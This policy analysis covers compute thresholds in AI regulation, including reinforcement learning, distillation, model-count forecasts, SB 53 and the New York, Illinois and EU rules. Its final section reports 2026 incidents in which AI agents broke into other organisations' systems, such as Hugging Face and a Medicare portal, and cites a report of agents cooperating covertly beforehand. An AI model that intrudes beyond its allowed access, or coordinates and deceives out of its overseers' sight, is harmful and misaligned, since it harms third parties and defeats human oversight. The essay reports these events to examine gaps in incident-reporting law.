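An invented example shows how little compute this can take. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 operations. It then gives the model a million problems and lets it attempt each one 16 times, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6 more. The total is

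8 × 10^11 × (1.6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 operations,

or about 1.4% of the pre-training. The model might become far better at mathematics and programming, but a regulator looking only at its compute would hardly notice a difference, and it would remain below 10^25.

If the developer did a hundred times as much reinforcement learning, that stage would take 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than the pre-training. The model would then cross the threshold under a law that counts later training, as the EU's does. Heim and Koessler propose counting only pre-training, which would leave the model exempt no matter how much reinforcement learning the developer did.

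Reinforcement learning also makes it harder for outsiders to estimate compute. Epoch AI did not use test scores to estimate the compute of OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models, because the usual relation between compute and scores may not apply to them. It thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, probably used fewer than 10^25 operations.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a model, often a smaller one, on the outputs of another model. Suppose a company has spent 3 × 10^26 operations training a large model. It has that model write 10 trillion tokens of worked answers, then trains a model with 20 billion parameters on them. Training the smaller model takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, 1/250 of the compute used to train the large one. The smaller model will usually be weaker than the large one, but it may be much better than any model the company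 could have trained on ordinary text with the same compute.

Counting the operations used to generate the training text narrows this gap but does not usually close it. The EU does this for private synthetic data. If the teacher model has 500 billion active parameters, generating 10 trillion tokens takes 10^25 operations. The smaller model would then cross the EU threshold but still be far below the American one.

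According to *Beyond FLOPs*, New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also covers models distilled from a model above the act's thresholds. California's law has no such clause. New York's approach makes sense because a distilled model gets its abilities from the original model. The rule is easiest to apply when one company makes both models. A small company that trains on text from another company's model may not know how much compute that model took, and the larger developer may not know what the small company is doing.

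### Compute spent when people use a model

A user can also get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example performs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. Making 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and picking the best takes 10,000 times as many. At the chip price and speed assumed earlier for training, those attempts would cost about $2.50. The real cost would probably be higher, because chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text.

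*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that using more compute to run a model could make one below a threshold as powerful as one above it. It reproduces a chart from the ARC Prize, a test of reasoning, in which performance had not levelled off after compute rose by a factor of 10,000. But it also notes that a model at GPT-4's level might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times the usual compute until engineers found ways to exploit it.

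Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU's AI Act, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary arrangements impose no requirements based on compute used after training. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured average, that an ability which takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model can make repeated attempts and reason at length.

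A legislator could try to add this computing to the total, but the total would then depend on how each customer uses the model. The developer would not know it before release, and one customer might push the model over the threshold while thousands of others did not. It seems more practical to test the model with a large amount of computing before release and report the result. Even then, an amount that is large at release may look small a year later, because the cost of using models at a given level of performance has been falling by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task, according to Epoch AI.

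### Counting the models above the lines

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 publicly disclosed models estimated to have used at least 10^25 operations. Its researchers looked at recent releases from companies with enough chips, the best performers on public tests, and the most downloaded open models. They thought another 22 models were below the threshold but could not confidently rule them out.

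Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. None of the high-precision estimates is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. So the public knows least about the training compute of three of the companies these laws were most clearly meant to cover.

Estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's models are highly uncertain. Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10^25 operations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. Anthropic told one writer that the model was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so outsiders cannot tell whether it exceeds the American threshold.

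#### Two forecasts

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models by projecting the total compute the world will use for AI. They combined two estimates of its growth, 3.4 and 6.3 times a year, and gave the lower one three times as much weight, which produced a median of 4.1. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

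The table gives their median for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% range in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

In the median forecast, 22 new models cross 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028, so the EU's regulators would have more work each year even if the law never changed.

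The method reproduced the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 within its ranges, but this is a weak test because it was built using those years. Its figure of 23 for the end of 2024 is stronger evidence because it is close to Epoch AI's count of 24, though that figure relied on the actual size of the year's largest known model.

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run from how much companies would spend on the biggest cluster of chips, how much computing each dollar would buy and how long training would last. It then estimated how many notable models would appear each year and how their training compute would compare with that of the largest run. The median forecast was 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure fell to about 10 with pessimistic assumptions about investment and rose to about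 80 with optimistic ones.

Both forecasts depend on a database of notable models, which leaves out many smaller ones. This omission matters little when a threshold is near the leading edge, but more as the threshold falls behind. Of at least 324 models thought to exceed 10^23 operations in 2025, only 156 met Epoch AI's criteria for notability. The forecasts also do not translate directly into numbers of regulated models. Kumar and Manning note, for example, that EU law would not apply to models offered only in China but might apply to companies that modify somebody else's model.

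#### What happened next

The count of 33 models above 10^25 in mid-2025 was already just inside Kumar and Manning's range for the end of that year. At 10^26, the same list had numerical estimates for only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative. Because the list stops in mid-2025, it can't be used to check the forecasts for 2026.

Other evidence suggests that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations grew more slowly than expected, or at least less visibly. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, and the largest run in its 2026 summary is Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10^26. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year after Grok-3, it would have reached about 4.5 × 10^27 by July 2026.

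Capability, however, kept rising. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability index. OpenAI's GPT-5 set a record of 150.0 on this index in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set one of 162.5 in June 2026. Six other models held the record in between, all from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. None came from xAI, although its models used the most training compute of any that outsiders can estimate.

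Either the other companies trained much larger models without disclosing it, or they made better models without using much more training compute. Both explanations may be partly right, and public estimates are not enough to tell how much each contributed. According to Willison, when Anthropic described the size of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it added that its future models would be much bigger, but that does not show how many of them passed 10^26. The small number of known models above that threshold is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts were too high.

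If developers did make better models without much more compute, models below a fixed threshold may not keep falling further behind the leaders. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations uses about a fifth as much compute as the largest known run. Its developer can make up that difference in about 18 months if algorithms improve threefold a year, or in about 11 months if they improve sixfold.

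### The lack of an independent check

If developers reported their compute accurately, regulators would know more than outsiders, but regulators cannot easily check the reports. Ansari (2026) concludes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures. None has an independent technical means of checking that a figure is right or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. A developer can also arrange its training to stay under a threshold, much as a swap dealer can slow its business before reaching $8 billion.

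Cloud companies' billing records are still the most practical check. But they don't cover developers' own data centres, and no single cloud company can add up a customer's work across several providers.

Classifiers can also try to recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use. Ansari cites some that were right 95% of the time, though nobody had systematically tested them against a customer trying to disguise the work. Even without disguises, most of a classifier's alarms can be false if training runs are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large computing jobs are AI training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It will find 19 of the runs but also flag 49 other jobs, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be false.

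A meter inside the chip would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but they are meant for debugging and software can access them, so a determined developer might tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chip companies had started in April 2026, the meters would not be widespread until late 2031 at the earliest.

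Reporting still has some value without a check, because companies face penalties for false statements and their employees may know the truth. But a threshold that depends on one undisclosed number is less reliable than the asset thresholds used in finance, where auditors and trading partners have their own records.

### Alternatives to a fixed line

Critics of compute thresholds have suggested several ways to replace or supplement them. Each requires a measurement, and the suggestions differ in who can make it and how early.

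| Basis of the threshold | Who measures it | When the figure is available |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of compute | The developer | Estimated before training |
| Compute relative to the largest run | The developer, plus somebody who knows every rival's total | After developers disclose the largest run |
| Capability tests | Developers, officials or outside testers | During or after training |
| Revenue | The company and its auditors | After the end of the year |
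| Research spending | The company and its auditors | Budgeted in advance, confirmed after the end of the year |

#### A line that moves with the largest run

Kumar and Manning examined a rule that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the training compute of the largest model so far. A regulator might update this threshold every three months. If the largest training run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Kumar and Manning estimate that the number of new models covered would stay between 14 and 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, though the 90% range for 2028 is 7 to 35.

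A steady number of models would help an agency plan its staffing, but the rule depends on how much compute was used to train the largest model, which its developer may keep secret. The rule also makes each company's duties depend on what its rivals train. If one developer trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and models just below that figure would become exempt without having changed.

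Hooker prefers a threshold based on rank, so that the law would cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, which summarizes her essay for policymakers, also recommends thresholds that adjust over time. Deciding which models to rank is difficult. The top tenth of the 324 models that Epoch AI knew of above 10^23 would be 32 models, but the top tenth of the 156 notable ones would be 16. Releasing hundreds of tiny models would also extend the law to more models at the top of the ranking, even if those models had not changed.

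Heim and Koessler see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better algorithms. If developers got three times as much from each operation as they did two years earlier, 4 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26. A threshold in these units would keep covering roughly the same abilities. But someone would have to choose the adjustment. If a regulator assumed a threefold gain each year and the true gain was sixfold, its estimate of effective compute would be too low by a factor of eight after three years.

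#### Capability tests

Testing whether a model can find security flaws or help plan a biological attack measures danger much more directly than compute does. Such tests can detect worrying capabilities in a small model improved by distillation or reinforcement learning, and avoid flagging a large model that does nothing worrying. Hooker would combine several measures into a risk index so that a law does not depend on one number.

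Tests come too late for a government that wants to know about plans. They also require officials to choose the questions, the passing score and the amount of computing the model may use, which matters because a model that fails with one attempt may pass with a thousand. Developers who run the tests themselves have an interest in a low score, while officials would need access and skilled staff to run them.

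Heim and Koessler think a law can use compute as the first filter and test results to choose the safeguards, so they consider it misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds. Such a law would still not cover a dangerous model below the compute threshold, so that threshold has to be low enough to allow for several years of improvement in algorithms.

#### Revenue and research spending

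Revenue is easy to audit, and a revenue threshold spares small companies. But revenue is a very poor guide to a model's properties, and the threshold may apply too late, since a company may release a powerful model before it has sold anything. Research spending is a better guide to what a company can build. A developer sets its budget in advance, so it knows roughly when it will cross a spending threshold. However, a company with many businesses can partly choose which costs count as AI research.

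Anthropic has proposed combining these measures with model size, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic's framework would limit federal rules to developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no products, but not a company that spent little beyond the $126 million estimated earlier for training a single model with 10^26 operations. The framework would still need a definition of "very large", which is difficult to set.

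Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune (2026) that the company tries to propose rules that slow down leading developers and favour smaller competitors. He pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs and how advanced a model is. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that large companies want regulation to keep others out, but it addresses competition, not safety. Exempting small firms is safe only if they cannot build dangerous models cheaply, and better algorithms make that less certain every year.

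#### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, have proposed an "entity-based" approach, in which the law applies to a company based on characteristics such as its spending on AI research, rather than on whether one of its models exceeds a compute threshold. The company and its auditors would measure the spending, so the regulator would not need to know how much compute each model used.

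For a reporting duty, a threshold based on a company's spending has a large advantage over a threshold for each model. The law could require a covered company to report on all its important models, including small ones, unreleased ones and ones that rely on heavy computing during use. A company that developed better algorithms would still be covered unless it also cut its spending. It would have to report on some harmless models too, but a regulator can limit that burden by asking for little detail about them.

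A spending threshold is weakest against dangerous models from small companies. A small firm that distils a capable model, or modifies someone else's openly released model, might spend too little to be covered. A legislator could keep a compute or capability threshold for small firms alongside the spending threshold for large ones, but this would make the law more complicated.

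## January 2025 to August 2026: a federal duty revoked, state and European duties in force

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he directed officials to review all government actions taken under Biden's AI order and undo any that hindered American leadership in AI. The Commerce Department never finalized the quarterly reporting rule it had proposed in September 2024, which depended on Biden's AI order.

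The federal duty had lasted about a year. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI could identify as exceeding the order's threshold, came out a month after the revocation. The duty covered planned training, so the government may have received reports about plans for such models, but it stopped requiring reports just as companies began to release them.

### The arguments for exempting large training runs

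The new administration argued that Biden's order burdened companies and threatened America's lead in AI. Industry groups made more detailed arguments later in 2025, when California was considering Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a reporting law for AI developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced several of their letters in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a July hearing, and more in a second analysis prepared in September, also titled *SB 53* (2025).

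The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a clerical error, and they wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that could receive one. The groups also pointed out that a developer may not know all the facts 15 days after discovering an incident. The final law partly addresses these objections by letting a developer report what it knows and amend the report later. A developer can also reuse the document it publishes with a new model instead of writing a separate one for the state.

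The Chamber of Progress, another industry association, warned that vague definitions could push AI development out of California or abroad. A similar argument at the national level is that American companies would have to file reports while their Chinese rivals did not. This argument is stronger against licences than against reports, because reporting does not delay training. The state laws also apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the developer is based, according to Mondaq (2026). California would still struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the United States, so foreign developers may have some advantage. But a government that believes it is in a race has its own reasons to find out what its companies are training and how well they protect it from theft.

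The argument about secrets was better. In July the Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected to a requirement that developers publish details of their cybersecurity, comparing it to a bank posting the locations of its security cameras online. This is a good reason to keep some information from the public, but not from the state. In September the coalition added that hackers or foreign governments might steal the reports from California's Office of Emergency Services, which would receive them. The law requires the office to restrict access to reports on internal use to staff who need them, and exempts both these reports and incident reports from public records requests. It is not yet known how well the office can protect them.

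Developers may also redact the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The industry groups preferred no duty to disclose sensitive information. Each company would then decide what was sensitive, and readers would not know that anything was missing.

Opponents of the federal rule had also attacked its legal basis, the Defense Production Act. A state statute is more secure because a governor cannot revoke it alone, but Congress could still override it, and the US constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak. According to the expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the duty is not too burdensome. The date of an incident easily meets that standard,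 but a company's assessment of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion.

Finally, voluntary disclosure is uneven, and a company can stop it when the information is unfavourable. Companies can still cite it as a reason that a law is unnecessary. In a 2024 index cited by the expert report, 14 large developers scored an average of 47% for disclosing risks and 31% for disclosing what they were doing about them. Anthropic, in a letter supporting SB 53, said the bill would formalise what it and many other leading developers were already doing, and that without a law, competition might tempt them to disclose less.

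### What the California experts advised

The expert report, published in June 2025, divides possible thresholds into four kinds. They can depend on the developer (its revenue or number of employees), the resources used to build the model (such as training compute), the model itself (such as its test results) or its effects (such as its number of users). The experts start from the principle that a threshold should match the law's purpose. A law against the misuse of dangerous abilities would ideally rely on tests for those abilities, but the experts were unsure which tests officials could trust. Counting users can also be difficult because the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it.

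Like Heim and Koessler, they concluded that legislators should use training compute only as a first filter, if at all. They were cautious about head count and other general measures of the developer, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They also wanted officials to be able to change the threshold and to replace the measure itself when it stops working.

### How SB 53 narrowed

The 8 July 2025 text of SB 53 covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one general model with more than 10^26 operations. Before the hearing on 16 July, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, agreed to several amendments that strengthened it and one that narrowed it by adding a revenue threshold of $100 million. By September he had narrowed it much further. The table compares the bill after the July amendments with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed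 on 29 September.

| | After the July amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | $100 million for all duties | $500 million for the heavier duties |
| Models covered | All of a covered developer's general models, unless it excluded them as posing no serious risk | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Who can change the definitions | Attorney General | Legislature |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
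| Unauthorised access to a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Summarised confidentially for the state |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $10 million | $1 million |

The committee justified the revenue threshold by quoting the experts' doubts about compute, and took the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal by Anthropic. This was an odd response, because the experts were worried partly that compute would miss dangerous models, and adding a second required condition could only reduce the number of developers covered. To catch the models that compute misses, the bill would have needed to cover developers that met either the compute threshold or another condition. The revenue threshold did serve the committee's other aim of protecting start-ups.

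The Chamber of Commerce's coalition noticed that the experts had advised against thresholds of this kind. In September it complained that the bill now covered powerful models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. That was an exaggeration, because a smaller developer with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations still has to publish basic facts about it and report critical safety incidents. But the law's fines for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers. The threshold uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no customers counts as small.

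The change in the models covered may matter even more. A developer might train one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and, a year later, use better methods to train a more capable one with 8 × 10^25. Under the July version, the first model would have made the developer subject to the law, and the duties would have covered the second model too unless the developer excluded it as safe. The enacted version requires the developer to report only on the first model, though it encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. The July bill was therefore closer to the proposals to regulate companies instead of models, and improvements in algorithms would have weakened it less.

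#### What counts as an incident

The definition of an incident creates a second threshold. The July amendments would have made a developer report the first time a model crossed one of the danger levels in its own safety plan, such as being able to give expert help with a biological weapon. That would have warned the state before anyone was hurt. The enacted law dropped this and defines a critical safety incident as one of four events:

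- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

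Only the last of these can occur before anyone is harmed. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most powerful model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until somebody was injured.

Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The default is every three months, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule. These summaries could reveal a danger earlier than an incident report would, but they depend on the developer's judgement of what is dangerous.

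#### Who can change the threshold

Until September, the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine a covered developer each year from 2027, but not to include poorly funded developers or those far behind the leaders. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected that the office lacked technical expertise and that elected legislators should decide whom a law covers.

The enacted law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions and advise the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must apply the expert report's criteria for a good proxy: how early a developer can know the test's result, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. If the legislature ignores the advice, the threshold stays where it is, unlike the CFTC's first threshold for swap dealers.

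The legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies, or from companies that trail the leaders, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and might need further legislation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and an amendment later brought it closer to California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the New York and California laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

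| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Main reports to the state | Incidents and summaries of risk from internal use | Incidents and registration | Incidents, summaries of risk from internal use, and registration |
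| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| How the threshold can change | New legislation, with yearly official advice | New legislation | New legislation |

Only California's law was in force in August 2026. Once the others take effect, a developer covered by all three will probably organise its reporting around the 72-hour deadline rather than California's 15 days. In Illinois the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. An early report may contain mistakes, but an incomplete warning on the third day is more useful to officials than a complete one two weeks later.

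Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent to the Illinois audit. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial interest in the developer. Lawyers disagree about how much of the audit report the public will see. According to National Law Review (2026), the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, whereas Mondaq describes a published summary and a report that goes to officials on request.

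An audit could reveal that a company has not followed its safety plan, or has miscounted the training compute of one of its several models. It is less likely to reveal that a company has wrongly declared all its models exempt, because such a company would see no need to hire an auditor.

Illinois will also forbid large developers from building or operating a frontier model in the state unless they keep a disclosure statement on file. The statement contains only details such as the company's identity, ownership, Illinois premises and contacts, although the ban on operating without one resembles a licensing rule. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company affected. The law's other penalties are larger, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are a tenth of the $10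 million and $30 million in the bill that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025.

Not all developers opposed these laws. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the state's House passed it unanimously, released a governance framework designed to fit all three states' rules. This suggests that the leading companies find the burden bearable. It may also suggest that they would like a national standard, since three nearly identical laws are easier to follow than several different ones.

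### How the European Union counts compute

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 settled several questions about who had to comply.

As a rough indicator, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A larger model that can only transcribe speech does not qualify, because it does one narrow task. At the price used earlier, 10^23 operations cost about $126,000, so this threshold exempts few serious developers. The duties at this level are fairly light, mainly documentation and respect for copyright. The heavier duties for systemic-risk models start at 10^25 operations.

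To decide whether a model has reached 10^25, a developer must add up the computing that went into improving its capabilities before release. Suppose a company uses:

- 7 × 10^24 operations for pre-training;
- 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data, including text it later discards;
- 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning.

The total is 1.05 × 10^25, so the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. California's law also counts the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it does not mention synthetic data, so the total under that law might be 9 × 10^24. For a developer close to a threshold, the difference could determine whether the law applies.

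Under the guidelines, a second company that modifies this model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third is 3.5 × 10^24 operations, or about $4.4 million of computing. A company that spent $1 million on fine-tuning would use about 8 × 10^23 operations, well below that limit. The second company may not know how much compute the original model used, for example because the developer keeps it secret. It can then apply the rule using a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model.

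The one-third rule is easy to apply but poorly measures how much a modification changes the risk. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model with about 1% of its pre-training compute, as in the earlier example, and removing a model's safety training can take even less. The Commission presumably wanted to spare thousands of companies heavy duties for small adjustments, which is sensible, but the rule also exempts small adjustments that make a model dangerous.

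California is even more lenient towards companies that modify someone else's model. Its definition of a frontier developer seems to require that the company itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had asked for the law to state explicitly that the original developer is not responsible for what others do to its model, but the final law does not.

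#### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year that developers had duties under the EU AI Act, the Commission could not fine them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models directly or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

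The power to evaluate models is especially useful because it lets the Commission test a developer's claim that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission cannot measure training compute independently, but it can demand the records behind a developer's figure, and a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions of euros has a strong reason not to falsify them.

### The federal alternatives of 2026

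The Trump administration did not want states to fill the gap left by the revocation of Biden's order. In December 2025 Trump directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. California's SB 53 already does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, and the state can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict.

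A 2026 executive order then set up a voluntary federal regime for frontier models. According to Mondaq, the order did not specify how much training compute would bring a model within the regime. It left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks. The White House also drew up a framework for testing models but did not publish it.

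This approach has reasonable arguments in its favor. The NSA knows more about computer attacks than a state emergency office, and it can change a threshold without waiting for a legislature. A published test of hacking ability might reveal which weaknesses in American systems worry the government most. Secrecy could also make it harder for developers to design models that fall just below the threshold, although they will learn something about where it is each time officials tell them whether a model is covered.

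Leaving the threshold unpublished prevents outsiders from checking whether it is a good one. Epoch AI could count the models above 10^25 and 10^26, and forecast how many more would follow, because those thresholds were public. Better Markets could criticise the ten-party test in the CFTC's analysis of swap dealers because the agency had published both the test and the data. Outsiders cannot identify a dangerous model that an unpublished threshold misses, and a company cannot tell whether a rival escaped testing because the rival's model was weaker or because officials favoured the rival. Members of Congress who have not seen the threshold cannot judge whether to replace it.

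Voluntary participation makes this worse, because if a developer releases a powerful model without a government test, people will not know whether the model fell below the threshold or the developer refused to take part.

Officials can publish a reporting threshold and still keep sensitive information secret. Form PF, for example, has public thresholds for private fund advisers, but the reports are confidential. If the threshold itself must remain secret, the government could still publish how many developers and models it covers, and let an inspector general or a congressional committee examine the ones it leaves out.

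The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would instead use thresholds for revenue and spending, which auditors can check. As with SB 53, which developers are covered depends largely on whether they must meet both thresholds or only one. A law that requires both would exempt a laboratory that spends heavily but has no customers.

An unpublished federal threshold would also do little to help the states. California's Department of Technology is supposed to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow, but it cannot do this without seeing the definition.

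## July to December 2026: incidents outside the reporting laws, and the proposal for a lower threshold

In the summer of 2026, about six months after SB 53 took effect, the public learned that AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) notes that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents. Whether an American authority was entitled to a report therefore depended mainly on SB 53.

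### Who learned of the incidents, and when

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools, and OpenAI was testing how well these could hack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found out four days later, on 20 July, that its agents were probably responsible.

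Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the earliest of these tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. In another case, an OpenAI agent got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

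None of these dates shows when a company told a public authority. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot find out from California's Office of Emergency Services whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed one. The office must begin publishing anonymised yearly summaries by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review. If the summary for 2026 listed no incidents, that would suggest neither company considered its break-ins reportable, but several incidents would be harder to interpret because the summary would not name the developers.

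### Applying SB 53

SB 53 requires a report only if a frontier developer discovers a critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models. The developer, the model and the event must each meet a separate definition.

The developers are the easiest to classify, because one model above 10^26 operations is enough to qualify. Anthropic said in December that most of its 2026 models were below that figure, which implies that at least one was not. OpenAI very probably qualifies too, though it does not publish its totals. Both companies have far more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the law's fines could apply to them.

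It is much harder to say whether the models qualify, because each model must itself exceed 10^26 operations and leading developers usually keep their totals secret. Anthropic, in its statement as reported, did not say whether Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 or the internal model was among those below the threshold. Outsiders also do not know how much compute was used to train the models behind OpenAI's agents.

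The definition of an incident excludes most break-ins by AI models, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, which a break-in at a software company or health portal would not normally do. The provision on unauthorised access covers people who steal or tamper with a frontier model, but not a model that enters somebody else's system.

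The provision on catastrophic risk comes closer. In the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the term covers a model that evades its developer's control, or that does something without meaningful human oversight that would be theft or extortion if a person did it. It also covers cyberattacks. The legislators therefore foresaw this kind of behaviour, but they limited the term to risks of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. A developer has to report only when such a risk has led to harm.

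The remaining provision covers models that deceive their developers to escape control. The Center for AI Safety titled an August newsletter "OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks", which suggests that a lawyer could rely on this provision in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply. But OpenAI would be the first to judge whether its agents had deceived it and whether this had materially increased catastrophic risk.

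The Medicare case illustrates another gap in the definition, which would not cover the loss of privacy even if an agent copied thousands of patients' records. Data breach laws might require a report, but usually from the organisation that was hacked. A hospital or software company may not know whose model attacked it, but its report can still be useful, much as European banks' reports revealed Archegos's positions.

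California's officials seem to read their law the same way. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new definitions that would include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack". CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law as setting a high bar, which campaigners wanted to lower to cover the recent hackings.

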